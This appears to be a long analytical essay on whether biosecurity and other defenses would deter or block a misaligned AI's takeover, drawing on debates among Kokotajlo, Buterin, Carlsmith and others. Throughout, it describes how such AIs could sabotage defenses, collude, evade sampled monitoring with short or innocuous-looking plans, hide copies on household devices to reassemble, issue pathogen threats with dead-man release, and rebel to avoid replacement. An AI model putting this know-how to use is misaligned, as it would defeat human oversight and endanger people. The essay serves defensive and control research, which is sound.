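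However, people can be suspicious without being able to act. Kokotajlo compares the employees of an AI company in 2028 to the public watching OpenAI in 2025. Many people did not want OpenAI to gain huge, unaccountable power, but they could not agree on whether it was behaving badly or just differently from how they would have liked. He expects some employees to conclude that their AI is dangerous but fail to convince enough of their colleagues. An AI's influence could therefore be visible for years without meeting organized resistance.

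An AI allied with a human faction would need to deceive fewer people, because some people would want what it offered. A leader who wants to seize power normally depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse, delay or alert the press. Greenblatt worries that obedient AIs would remove that obstacle by doing the work themselves. A misaligned AI could also do this work while pursuing its own goals, and the leader would bring legal authority that the AI lacked.

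The difficulty is that neither side could easily trust the other. In the replies to Buterin's essay, Thane Ruthenis argued that humans could never enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they stopped being useful. Even tools for checking that it was keeping the bargain would be worthless if it had designed them. A faction that understood this would have good reason to refuse, but an ambitious one might take the risk, especially if it feared that a rival would accept first. The AI would be taking a risk too, since any member of the faction could expose it in exchange for a pardon.

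### Could many local forces stop an army of robots?

Kokotajlo objected to Buterin that a hack-proof power grid would not save France from a robot army built by the world's two largest economies. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the same discussion that Buterin had already suggested an answer, which is to have local authorities run physical security, including protection from drones, and to keep them from all falling under one AI's influence. Some police forces today are centralized and others are local, and governments will have to make that choice again if AI transforms security. If they spread control among many authorities and suppliers, the single army that Kokotajlo imagines would not exist, even inside the United States.

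Finnveden doubted that this would be enough, because he thought it unlikely that all the AI police forces in the United States could compete with the national military. A town's drones might stop a burglar or a small terrorist group, but they would face weapons designed for fighting other great powers. He found it more promising to divide control within the military. The government may want several companies to supply its AI anyway, so different systems could end up running different units.

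If three suppliers each had a 50 percent chance of producing a misaligned AI, and the chances were independent, the chance that all three AIs were misaligned would be one in eight. But Demski noted that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, which makes it more likely that all the AIs would be misaligned. Finnveden worried most that several misaligned AIs might overthrow humanity jointly and divide the gains.

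Tom Davidson asked why AIs plotting a takeover would side with one another instead of with humans. Any one of them could reveal the plot for a reward. Humans could also back their offers with laws and courts, whereas the conspirators would be relying on promises from other AIs that were lying and breaking the law. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other once they have destroyed the old rules.

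Finnveden favored trying such deals but didn't expect them to work reliably. The AIs would probably find some way to communicate, and if they were capable enough, humans might be unable to judge which of them was telling the truth. He also put the chance that humans would offer the AIs a large share of all future resources below 50 percent, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson replied that an AI that valued each additional unit of resources less than the last might accept a much smaller share, and Finnveden agreed that this would be easier.

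Kokotajlo accepts that the United States could build up its robot forces safely even if every AI from its leading company were misaligned. In his scenario it doesn't, because the precautions would slow it in the race with China, its leaders have already decided that the AIs are trustworthy, and the AIs lobby against the precautions. So governments might be able to close the robot route, but only if they divide control of the robots before they feel any need to. They would also have to buy respirators before they feel any need to, although a country can do that without weakening its own army.

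### Strategies that nobody has listed

All these comparisons leave out what Carlsmith calls superhuman strategies. A sufficiently capable AI might use a plan that people couldn't block in advance because they could never have thought of it, and couldn't interrupt because they wouldn't recognize it.

Overseers can catch a dangerous action only if they look at it, and Carlsmith notes that they may have time to check only a sample of what an AI does. Suppose they check one action in ten at random and always recognize a harmful one. A plan that needs 5 harmful actions would escape notice 59 percent of the time, but one that needs 50 would do so only about 0.5 percent of the time. This favors short plans and plans made of steps that look harmless on their own. Overseers might also notice the harmful actions only after the AI had finished.

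Carlsmith thinks that blocking a superintelligence's strategies would require help from other AIs that have superhuman abilities and that humans can trust. Humans wouldn't need this help against a weaker AI if they could detect every strategy available to it, but an AI of roughly human ability overall might still be far better than people at a few dangerous things.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute, a research organization, argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence gives to whoever has it, whether or not an AI ever rebels. A deep understanding of nature helps people both build and destroy. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors, much of modern medicine, and nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might quickly discover what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more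 than 90 percent of people. Human researchers might have taken centuries to find it, or never found it.

If there are many recipes for catastrophe, closing the biological route achieves little, because an AI that could design a pathogen could also discover another recipe. Nielsen expects that the usual practice of dealing with each danger as it arises will work for a while, but will fail if discoveries come faster than institutions can respond.

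But he knows of no confirmed recipe for ruin, and his main candidates suggest that an attacker would have few distinct options. An engineered virus and mirror bacteria are both biological, so an attacker who switched between them would still have to get past respirators and filters, though mirror bacteria would be harder to keep out. His other candidate is an easily made nuclear weapon. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that a very simple design existed, and at least two people later produced plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, none of these bombs was ever built, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Someone would still have to obtain that material even if an AI improved the design.

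A recipe for ruin also differs from a route to takeover. Nielsen begins with a doomsday cult that wants everyone dead and has no plans for afterward. An AI that wanted to rule would need its computers, power supply and factories to survive, so many of the easiest ways to cause destruction would be useless to it.

The number of routes therefore matters less than how difficult each one is. If an AI has a 60 percent chance of success with its best route and 10 percent with each of fifty others, and it gets only one attempt, closing the best route cuts its chance from 60 percent to 10 percent. The greenhouse gases RAND considered are another route, but few attackers would choose them over a pathogen.

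Nobody knows where the unknown routes fall on that scale. We can't infer that they are easy because a superintelligence is clever, or hard because humans haven't found them. Suppose there are 20 unknown routes, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being as good for the AI as the route that defenders have closed. The chance that at least one is as good would be about 18 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it would be about 88 percent. No evidence favors 1 percent over 10 percent, or supports the number 20.

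The remaining routes' chances of success would probably not be independent, because nearly any plan to overpower humanity would need energy, materials and something that can act in the physical world. Careful control of robots and weapons would therefore make many unlisted routes harder at once. It would help least against a plan that worked entirely through people.

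## Who would build the defenses, and against how capable an AI?

Much of the dispute over closing routes depends on how capable the AI is and whether defenders have a trustworthy AI of similar strength. Buterin and his critics largely agree that air filters work, but they disagree about who would be making and installing them by the time a hostile AI was ready to attack.

### The second-strongest AI

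In AI 2027, the leading AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels by 2030. Buterin, in the essay that Kokotajlo reposted, argues that if the strongest AI can do that, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by the same date. The defender has the easier job, so its AI doesn't need to be as good as the attacker's. He thinks defense is unrealistic only if one developer gets far ahead of everyone else, so he wants AI technology to spread. He distrusts plans to build a single dominant AI and make sure it is well behaved, because nobody would have countermeasures if the plan failed.

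Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He agrees that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack in time. He also worries about relying on one dominant AI, and would prefer that governments regulate AI development together. But his scenario contains no friendly rival. In his version of 2028, the leading companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors, and nearly all new technology then comes from the AIs of OpenBrain and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. Both companies' AIs are misaligned, so the second-strongest AI would have no reason to install good filters, even though it would be able to.

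### Sabotaged defenses

Demski made the same objection in more general terms. The defenses in Buterin's essay would come from AI, and in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition. Those AIs could fail to invent a device that would block a takeover, or make a poor version of it. For example, Buterin finds it implausible that people in 2030 would lack a wearable device that makes treatments for new infections and injects them on the spot. Kokotajlo would agree if an honest superintelligence were competing with the dishonest ones. Without one, the only AIs able to design the device would want it to fail.

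Tom Davidson asked whether the AIs could do this without being caught. Humans might notice that an AI had missed an idea it should have found, and retrain it, perhaps removing its misalignment. He suggested a test in which employees who wanted better defenses would ask their AI for the 50 most promising projects and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts came up with a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence against the AI.

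Kokotajlo replied with his comparison to OpenAI in 2025. He argued that if the company's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentration of power, they would be developing rules to limit their own authority and lobbying to make such rules mandatory for every AI company. They weren't, but few people took this as proof of bad intent. If outside experts listed the ten best reforms, OpenAI would quite possibly be pursuing none of them. A misaligned AI could likewise fund impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

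An example with invented numbers shows why both of them have a point. Suppose five projects would each block the AI's plans, and the experts have a 60 percent chance of thinking of each one. They would list three of the five on average, and would have about a 99 percent chance of listing at least one. Suppose also that the experts list 50 projects in total, including three that would block the AI's plans. An honest AI might leave out 20 of the 50 because it ranked projects differently, while a dishonest AI that always left out those three would miss about 22. The experts would have found the right projects without learning that the AI was hiding them.

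That would still be useful, because employees could go ahead with the experts' projects without settling whether the AI was honest. The test works well for defenses that humans already understand, such as filters. It can't reveal that a device is missing if no human would have thought of it, and it doesn't stop an AI from doing poor work on a project it has agreed to.

Davidson thought OpenBrain was unlikely to go to this much trouble, though he remained more optimistic than Kokotajlo. Lukas Finnveden then questioned the comparison with OpenAI. He wrote that a few nonprofits might not sway OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together probably could, and that OpenBrain's staff would have that kind of power over their own AIs if they all wanted better defenses. Kokotajlo conceded this, explaining that he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and worried about China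 and terrorists, with only a few junior employees suspicious of it.

The sabotage argument therefore depends heavily on whether the people in charge already distrust their AI, and it also depends on how well they can test it. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, thought that being able to evaluate an AI's alignment might matter more in 2028 than being able to build an aligned one. Misaligned AIs would have to keep humans from discovering a reliable test. Lifland expected a superintelligence to manage this, but thought that having to do so could seriously constrain an AI that was only somewhat superhuman.

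### How much a six-month lead matters

Kokotajlo thinks a trustworthy AI six months behind a misaligned one would probably lose. The stronger AI might think of an attack the defenders hadn't considered, or find a way to undermine their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Davidson replied that a takeover and a large building program would both take years, so a six-month delay seemed fine.

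Each of them may be right about a different kind of work. If filters take three years to install everywhere and the attacker needs the same three years to build its robots, a defender who starts six months late will have finished five-sixths of the job when the robots are ready. But if AI has made research 50 times faster, six months of research equals 25 years at the old speed, and the defender might be preparing for weapons the attacker replaced long ago. The lead should matter most in finding software flaws or inventing new weapons, and least when people already know the threat and the remedy, as with airborne infection.

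Kokotajlo also expects the most trustworthy AI to fall behind, because making an AI safe takes time. He thinks the necessary precautions would delay a company by more than three months, which on his estimates would make it too late to help. If Davidson is right that defenders can be six months late and still succeed, a company that spent four or five months on precautions could still protect everyone else. Davidson concluded that Buterin's argument should make people happier about a world in which only one company solves alignment, and that it gives them a reason to oppose merging all the companies into a single project.

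### Whether misaligned AIs would side with each other

If every advanced AI were misaligned, humans might still survive by playing them off against each other. GideonF, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, imagined three such AIs. One of them might get a third of all future resources by joining the other two, or 80 percent by helping humans defeat them. Suppose the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and is sure that the three AIs would win together. It would do better to side with humans if it thought there was more than a 42 percent chance that they would win and keep their promise to it.

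Having to share the gains from a takeover also makes rebellion less attractive to an AI, as Carlsmith notes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. In the earlier model, an AI that values sole control at 100 and cooperation with humans at 30 needs at least a 30 percent chance of success to rebel. If it expects only a third of the gains, it needs a 90 percent chance. This protection largely disappears if the AI has modest wants. An AI that valued a third of the world's resources at 90 would need only a 33 percent chance, but humans could also satisfy it with relatively few resources.

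An AI would have to believe the humans' offer. Davidson noted that humans have the advantage of laws and courts, and that only a few people would need to agree to pay. Finnveden answered that a few people can't easily give an AI lasting legal rights, or weapons with which to enforce a bargain, although an AI that didn't want much might accept a large amount of bitcoin. He thought the AIs would try to make sure that each still had bargaining power after the takeover and didn't need to trust the others. Carlsmith adds in the seventh essay of his series that the plotters could raise their own offers, starting a bidding war in which humans would have to offer more for the AI's loyalty.

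The AI would also have to convince humans that the other AIs were plotting. Davidson thought it might have evidence that people could understand, such as a record of another AI trying to copy itself off the company's computers. A careful plotter would avoid leaving such evidence and choose a plan too complicated for any informer to explain, but that would rule out some of its simpler plans.

Humans could lose even if the AIs never cooperated. Carlsmith describes a case in which one company's AI rebels, people ask another company's AI to help stop it, and the second AI then rebels for its own reasons. Setting AIs against each other could prevent a joint attack but still leave humans without a reliable defender.

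### Does it take a superintelligence to stop one?

Carlsmith has examined the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can prevent a superintelligent agent from gaining the power to take over. An agent here means a system that makes plans and carries them out. If the hypothesis is true, defenders have to create more superintelligent agents to guard against the ones they fear. Those AIs would be strong enough to take over together, so the defense would itself open a new route to takeover.

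Carlsmith finds the hypothesis worryingly plausible, but not obviously true. He points out that some defensive work, such as looking for hidden weaknesses in code or judging whether a proposed action is suspicious, doesn't require an agent with long-term goals. Humans can check some tools themselves, and in some settings defense may be so much easier than attack that weaker defenders can win. It is also unclear how much advantage a single superintelligence would have over a large number of fast AIs that were only somewhat better than humans.

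These doubts help Buterin's case more than they might seem to, because he needs only an AI that can get filters installed and software checked, which takes far less ability than matching the strongest AI at everything. However, Carlsmith is very skeptical of any safety plan that depends on reliably blocking a superintelligence without help from better-than-human AIs that people can trust.

### The sweet spot

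Carlsmith places more hope in an earlier period, a "sweet spot" when AIs could greatly improve humanity's ability to deal with its problems but could not overpower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. People could use them to strengthen security, study alignment and prepare for more capable systems.

Because the definition takes countermeasures into account, closing routes can enlarge the sweet spot. Suppose, on an invented scale of ability, that AIs become very useful to defenders at 50 and could take over by the biological route at 60, by hacking at 62 and by a robot war at 80. Closing only the biological route raises the top of the sweet spot from 60 to just 62, because an AI could then take over by hacking instead. Closing both the biological and hacking routes raises it to 80, tripling the range of AIs that defenders can use. That extra range could be valuable even if a later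 AI found another way to take over.

Carlsmith expects limits on an AI's options to help most when the AI is roughly human-level, because it then has fewer strategies that people can't anticipate or recognize, and humans can still offer it something in return for cooperation. But its abilities would probably be uneven, so people might still be unable to detect its plans for hacking.

Using such AIs to build defenses brings back the problem of sabotage. An AI assigned to find weaknesses might deliberately leave one in place, and an AI assigned to monitor another might not report what it saw. Carlsmith distinguishes trusted workers, such as humans and AIs too weak to scheme, from untrusted ones that might be scheming. One way to test an untrusted monitor is to show it convincing fake attacks and see whether it reports them.

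Testing with fakes works better on a monitor than on an attacker. An AI that attacks at only one opportunity in a thousand will rarely fall for a fake one, and it loses little by waiting. A monitor that ignored only one attack in a thousand would report the other 999, including real attacks by the AIs it wanted to help. To help them, it has to ignore real attacks consistently, and if it can't tell those from the fakes, it will ignore the fakes too and be caught.

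Distance may also make collusion harder. Carlsmith doubts that an AI repairing software at a biology laboratory in Indonesia would be colluding directly with a superintelligence on OpenAI's servers. Defenders can also test an escape plan in pieces. If an AI would need five steps to get out, they can have another AI attempt each step separately, so that no single success lets an AI escape. The tests are less informative if the AI doing the testing secretly holds back.

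Carlsmith considers all these methods extremely risky when the untrusted AI is a superintelligence, which might find ways to collude that nobody had tested for. He wants each generation of AIs to help make the next one trustworthy, so that defenders depend less on limiting its options. Even occasional access to a slow, expensive trusted AI would be a significant advantage, for example in checking a vaccine design from an untrusted one.

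### Defenses that people can install and check themselves

A misaligned AI can secretly sabotage a defense only if people need AI to create it, run it or judge whether it works. The table below gives rough judgments for the defenses discussed so far.

| Defense | Could people have it ready without advanced AI? | How a misaligned AI might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | Yes | Persuade governments not to buy them |
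| Building filters and glycol | Mostly, after more testing | Persuade owners not to bother, or switch off networked fans |
| Wastewater sequencing | Partly | Delete an unfamiliar virus from the results |
| New vaccines and antivirals | Slowly | Delay the research or hide a flaw in the design |
| Software with mathematical proofs | For small programs | Exploit an error in the proof checker |
| Personal AI that warns of manipulation | No | Prevent anyone from building a trustworthy version |

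Respirators do best because they already exist, they contain no software, and a laboratory can measure how many particles get through. Viliam, another commenter, suggested that an AI might invent a virus together with a filter that stopped every virus except that one. He acknowledged that this might be hard, and it would be with a filter that works by trapping particles. His other suggestions are harder to dismiss, namely that an AI could make preparing for disaster seem foolish, or keep a list of people who own filters and send drones after them.

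Of the defenses in the table, the last has the worst timing. Buterin wants each person to have an AI that is only slightly less capable than the persuaders it guards against. Kokotajlo predicts that nobody could build one until 2028, when OpenBrain's AIs might already be undermining anyone who tried. Academics or small companies might learn to make a trustworthy human-level AI that year, but that would be too late, and the leading AIs could slow them down further with regulation and distractions. Respirators don't have this problem, because factories can make them years before any AI could interfere.

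It is unclear whether anyone will order these defenses. Before reading Buterin's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. He added that even after COVID, governments had not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. His examples don't prove that defenders will always be late, but respirator stockpiles are nearly empty even without sabotage by an AI, which fits his view.

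Buterin calls his approach armoring the sheep instead of hunting down the wolves. He prefers it partly because a powerful AI could turn a system of universal surveillance against the people it was meant to protect. Kokotajlo also likes such defenses where they are practical, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody can wear body armor all day. He believes superintelligence is similar, and that the best protection is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any time are trustworthy. The two approaches are compatible, since defenses installed early could give people more time to make the AIs trustworthy.

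### What follows for each attacker

Defenders will usually have better AI than terrorists, because companies and governments get new models first, so a six-month lead favors the defenders. The defenders' own AI is a sabotage risk only if it is misaligned, and even then it would seldom gain anything by helping a terrorist. Filters could be an exception, because an AI that wanted to keep the biological route open for itself might do poor work on them, which would also leave people exposed to terrorists.

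Buterin's argument is strongest when the attacker is a misaligned AI of roughly human ability. Human experts can still compete with its ideas and inspect much of its work, and it would have to plot with other AIs through channels that people might be monitoring. The main weakness is that the company's leaders have to be willing to suspect a system that is making them money. This stage could also be short. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in one year, a three-year program to install filters won't be finished in time.

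If the attacker is a superintelligence, the outcome depends mostly on whether the defenders have a trustworthy AI that is nearly as capable. With its help, they could plausibly keep many defenses working, especially those that take a long time to build but little cleverness to maintain. Otherwise, they would have only the defenses they had already installed and could run themselves, most of which protect against pathogens.

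## Is a partial closure still worth having?

A partial closure can be worth having even if the AI switches routes, because the next route may be slower, easier to notice or less useful for making threats. Closing a route may also deter some AIs from attacking at all. But it could backfire if it made people complacent or led an AI to wait for a better opportunity. There is almost no direct evidence of how a misaligned AI would respond.

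### Deterring an AI that has something to lose

Buterin argues that an AI already in a powerful position would have a strong reason not to attack if the attack would probably fail, even in part. This is deterrence by denial, the term Snyder-Beattie used when he told 80,000 Hours that protective measures could make biological weapons less appealing to future AI systems.

The risk of a partial failure deters the AI only if that failure would leave the AI worse off. Consensus-1, the merged AI in AI 2027, could fail in its pathogen attack and keep its robots and factories, so Kokotajlo would still expect it to have the advantage in a war. Humans would need to retain some way to hurt it, such as control of its electricity.

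An AI that expects humans to shut it down has little to lose by attacking. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a fixed reward for every step it runs. In the main example, the AI values each step 1 percent less than the one before and has a 1 percent chance of being shut down at each step. Cooperation is worth about 50 steps of reward. A takeover ends the risk of shutdown and is worth 99 steps, minus a one-time loss, so the AI attacks unless that loss exceeds about 49 steps.

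Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds, but defenses mainly change the chance of success. If a failed attempt ends in shutdown, and we ignore the one-time cost, the AI breaks even when its chance of success equals the value of cooperation divided by 99.

| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of cooperation, in steps of reward | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
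| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% |

If defenders lowered the AI's best chance of taking over from 60 percent to 40, they would deter an AI that faced a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step. An AI that faced a 10 percent risk would still attack, although it would fail more often. An AI that faced a 0.1 percent risk would not have attacked even with a 60 percent chance. This closure changes the AI's decision only if the risk is between about 0.7 and 1.5 percent per step.

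AI companies replace their models often, so many AIs may belong near the bottom of the table. Gruetzemacher (2026) concedes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI may take significant risks if it knows its developer will soon replace it. Snyder-Beattie, citing Greenblatt, described an AI that gambles on devastating humanity with biological weapons and then rebuilding. Good filters would lower its chance of success, but it might still try if it saw no chance otherwise.

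Developers could give such an AI more to lose. Carlsmith suggests that they commit to saving copies of their models, so that people could later learn what each one wanted and reward it if it had cooperated. The reward would have to depend on good behavior, because an AI would lose less from a failed attack if developers saved and rewarded every copy regardless. Carlsmith opposes threatening AIs with punishment, partly because he thinks a future in which powerful agents carry out threats against one another could be among the worst possible. Denying an AI these routes avoids this problem, since a filter doesn't harm the AI.

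Closing routes may also make more AIs willing to bargain. According to *Making deals with early schemers*, a post from Redwood Research, misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over may have few other good options, so they might accept payment for revealing their misalignment. Some of them may also want little in return. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts schemers that need control of the whole world's resources with AIs that mainly want a good score, and says people could satisfy many of the second kind with modest resources.

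Saklakov also finds that peace is unstable if an AI loses nothing by attacking. Humans who know this have a reason to shut it down first, which gives it a reason to act before they do. Defenses that made an attack not worthwhile would give humans less reason to shut the AI down, and the AI would then have more to lose by attacking. However, each side in his model knows the other's incentives, and a real government would have to guess at the AI's.

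### Time that a slower route gives defenders

Suppose an AI could release pathogens now with a 60 percent chance of taking over. If defenders close that route, the AI needs another 15 months to build enough robots for the same 60 percent chance. If humans have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering and stopping it, it has a 46 percent chance of avoiding that for all 15 months, so its overall chance of takeover falls to 28 percent. If the monthly chance of discovery is 1 percent, the overall chance falls only to 52 percent.

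A patient AI could use the same months to gain strength. If its chance of winning with robots rose to 90 percent and the monthly chance of discovery was 1 percent, waiting would give it a 77 percent chance overall. But then it would do better to wait even with the biological route open, since that route gives it only a 60 percent chance. Closing the route would therefore make no difference, unless the AI was impulsive and the closure made things worse by forcing it to plan more carefully.

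Delay is more dangerous after an AI has escaped. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable AI is operating independently but hasn't yet spread to backup computers, so people can still find the machines it needs. If they miss that period, the AI may become part of systems they can't easily switch off. Carlsmith gives the extreme example of an AI fighting a war for its country. Even if its commanders realized it was attempting a takeover and could still freeze it, doing so might let the enemy invade.

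### What people could do after losing control

Gruetzemacher's paper is about what to do when an AI is already operating outside anyone's control. He starts with containment, which means cutting the AI off from the data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs. The mildest measures affect a single data center. Stronger ones shut down groups of data centers or large parts of the internet, and the most extreme switch off electricity and industrial production. The most extreme measures could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so he would reserve them for when an AI takeover was imminent.

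Containment doesn't destroy the AI. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI has hidden pieces of itself on many household devices, and a small program that follows the news. When reports suggest that the restrictions are easing, the program reassembles the AI, which can try again using what it learned from the first attempt. To prevent this, people would have to find the hidden pieces before restoring normal service, replace much of the equipment, or keep some restrictions indefinitely.

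He hopes preparation can let humans regain control in situations where they otherwise never could, though with extreme sacrifices. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a coded permission from a system under human control, with the check built into their hardware. Power stations could have manual shutdowns that no hacker could override. These measures don't require defenders to outthink a superintelligence, but they would fail if officials trusted the AI enough to let it manage the permissions.

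Gruetzemacher also favors regulating dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. He argues that if governments monitored the equipment for engineering pathogens or for building objects atom by atom, they would shrink the attack surface, the set of ways an AI could succeed, and also make attacks harder for terrorists.

A smaller attack surface would help most if it left the AI with only uncertain methods, such as persuasion. Gruetzemacher wants regulation and better security to do this by removing the most dependable methods. He warns that policymakers may design protections only for human attackers, and that these could be too weak against an advanced AI. He admits that regulation is politically harder than security engineering.

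His paper is a framework for planning and doesn't test any of these measures. It leaves out how people would detect an escaped AI or confirm that an alarm was real, although the extra time from a slower route helps only if someone notices the danger. He acknowledges that he also gives little attention to international cooperation, and an AI with copies in several countries could survive a shutdown in one of them.

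### Evidence that an AI might leave behind

A route that needs more steps or people gives the AI more chances to get caught. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, suggest that safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" the actions of even a superintelligence. In their example, two people exchange a secret message that an AI wants to read. When the AI learns to find stored encryption keys, they move the keys off the network. They eventually use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Without the key, every message of that length is equally likely, so intelligence alone can't reveal the right one. The AI has to steal the key or manipulate one of the people, and either attempt could expose the AI.

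Vermeer and Heitzenrater also recommend requiring several people to approve an important action. Suppose an AI needs approval from three officials and approaches all of them. Each has a 20 percent chance of agreeing, a 40 percent chance of refusing quietly and a 40 percent chance of reporting the request. If they decide independently, all three agree less than 1 percent of the time, and at least one reports the AI 78 percent of the time. But officials who have all relied on the same AI for years may not decide independently, and a request from a trusted adviser may not seem worth reporting.

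Even a huge project can hide its purpose from the people working on it. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of scientists, many of whom didn't know they were part of it. Most of the staff at a large plague institute thought they were helping prevent plague, while a small inner group used their results to make weapons. An AI could divide up its work the same way, and most of its staff would honestly tell an inspector that they were doing something useful.

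An inspector also has to pick out the dangerous project from many ordinary ones. Suppose one in 1,000 large robot orders is part of a takeover plan, and inspectors catch 90 percent of dangerous orders but also flag 5 percent of innocent ones. For every 1,000 orders, they will raise about 50 false alarms and at most one real one, so each alarm has less than a 2 percent chance of being real. Few people have an innocent reason to order pieces of the smallpox genome, whereas companies buy robots all the time. Closing the biological route could therefore push an AI toward an activity that is harder to distinguish from ordinary business.

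Carlsmith illustrates a similar difficulty with two equally skilled robbers, one who has to steal a painting from a museum and one who has to protect it. The defender may realize that there are countless ways to steal the painting and that most look innocent until it is too late. The extra evidence from slower routes will help most if people have decided in advance what no AI may do, such as control its own off switch, so that they don't have to judge an AI's motives.

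### Threats to release a pathogen

An AI could benefit from a pathogen without releasing it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Snyder-Beattie for 80,000 Hours, imagined an AI announcing that it had gone rogue and had biological weapons that could kill everyone. The AI would have a strong bargaining position against people who wanted to shut it down, and the disease couldn't infect it.

Protection against a pathogen weakens an AI's threat to release it. Suppose a government believes that the pathogen would kill half the population, and that there is a one in five chance the AI would release it if the government refused its demands. The expected death toll from refusing would then be 10 percent of the population. If respirators and clean air cut the death toll from a release to 5 percent, the expected toll from refusing would fall to 1 percent. The government would find it easier to refuse, and an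 AI that predicted a refusal would have less reason to make the threat.

Incomplete protection may not be enough to counter an AI's threats. Protection that worked for 90 percent of Americans would leave about 34 million people exposed, and few elected leaders would accept that risk if the AI's first demand seemed small. The AI could also threaten a poorer country that had no respirators, or switch to threatening power supplies and hospitals. Switching methods may therefore be easier for an AI making threats than for one attempting a takeover, because a threat has to frighten people but doesn't have to give the AI lasting control.

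An AI might not carry out its threat, since releasing the pathogen would gain it nothing once humans had shut it down. But it could arrange for the pathogen to be released automatically after a shutdown. Snyder-Beattie said that Soviet planners seem to have thought of contagious weapons partly as a way to retaliate after an attack on their country. If the pathogen were released, respirators that people already had at home would still save lives, even if they hadn't prevented the threat.

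Humans also need credible threats. Gruetzemacher argues that the threat of a widespread shutdown will deter an AI only if the AI believes people would carry it out, which is doubtful if the shutdown could cause mass starvation. Food reserves, medicine and backup power would make the threat more believable. He suggests starting with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

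### How closing a route could backfire

Closing a route might prevent an early failure that would have warned people. Suppose an early AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over with pathogens, and a later, stronger AI would have a 40 percent chance. If defenders close the biological route, the early AI doesn't try, and the later one's chance falls to 30 percent. If they leave it open, the early AI attacks and usually fails. Compared with the 30 percent risk when the route is closed, the total risk is then 19 percent if people respond well enough to cut the later AI's chance to 10 percent, but 37 percent if they cut it only to 30 percent.

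In this example, leaving the route open is better only if the warning cuts the later risk to below about 22 percent. COVID is a discouraging precedent, since respirator stockpiles remained small afterward. Snyder-Beattie thinks COVID was deadly enough to kill many people but not to make society do whatever was needed to stop it. South Korea contained the earlier SARS virus, which was roughly ten times as deadly. A failed AI attack that killed few people might therefore have little effect on policy, and one that killed many would be a terrible way to get a warning. Defenses can also create warnings, because some attacks that would have succeeded will fail.

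A second danger is that closing the conspicuous routes favors AIs that are good at concealment. Fewer open attacks could mean that AIs had become safer, or that the dangerous ones were waiting. People might also fail to resist an AI that gave useful advice, even if they would fight one that was killing them.

False confidence could cancel the benefit. Suppose new defenses cut the chance that any one AI takes over from 20 percent to 15 percent, and a government then feels safe enough to allow two such AIs instead of one. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one takes over rises to 28 percent. Buterin still supports slowing down superintelligence, improving alignment and making AI companies more transparent, and he says nobody should treat his arguments as near-certainties, so he isn't encouraging this trade. Governments and companies might be less careful, especially if the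 defenses had been expensive.

### What would show that an AI had been deterred

Researchers could test this with a simulated company. They would give an AI a goal, several forbidden ways to achieve it and a permitted option that was worth less. In half of the runs, chosen at random, they would block the easiest forbidden method. An AI that only switched methods would break the rules as often as before, while one that was deterred would choose the permitted option more often. Researchers could then make that option more valuable, or tell the AI that its developer would replace it the next day, to see whether having more or less to lose changed its behavior.

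After fixing a weakness, an AI company could also check records from real use to see whether rule-breaking declined overall or moved elsewhere. The AI agents that got around restrictions in 2026 are some evidence for substitution, but they were mostly trying to complete tasks or get better scores, so their behavior is a poor guide to whether an AI with long-term plans would risk everything on a difficult takeover.

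The published case for deterrence consists mainly of arguments. Saklakov offers a model with illustrative numbers, Gruetzemacher argues that resilience would deter an AI but doesn't test it, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater call their central claim a hypothesis. Small experiments could improve the evidence, but they can't reproduce an AI's decision about whether to attempt a takeover, which matters most. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that trying to take over is rational for an AI only if it believes it has a realistic chance of success, and a weak AI in a simulated company has no such chance. A stronger AI might behave well because it recognized the test, and the results would look the same as if the closed route had deterred it.

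## How much priority should biosecurity get as a way to reduce AI risk?

Biosecurity deserves high priority, but mostly because of pandemics and human attackers. Its effect on the risk of AI takeover is smaller and much less certain, because an AI blocked from using bioweapons could switch to another route. Biosecurity is therefore a useful addition to alignment research, which tries to give AIs the goals people intend, but a poor replacement for it.

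### What each kind of attacker would do instead

The substitution objection doesn't reduce the benefit of filters against natural pandemics, because a natural outbreak has no attacker who could switch to another weapon. The virus may evolve to spread more easily, but a filter can still trap it. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the Center for Global Development puts the chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID within 25 years at about 50 percent. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID led to about 15 million deaths in its first two years. If barriers halved the death toll of a similar pandemic, they would save nearly four million lives on average over those 25 years.

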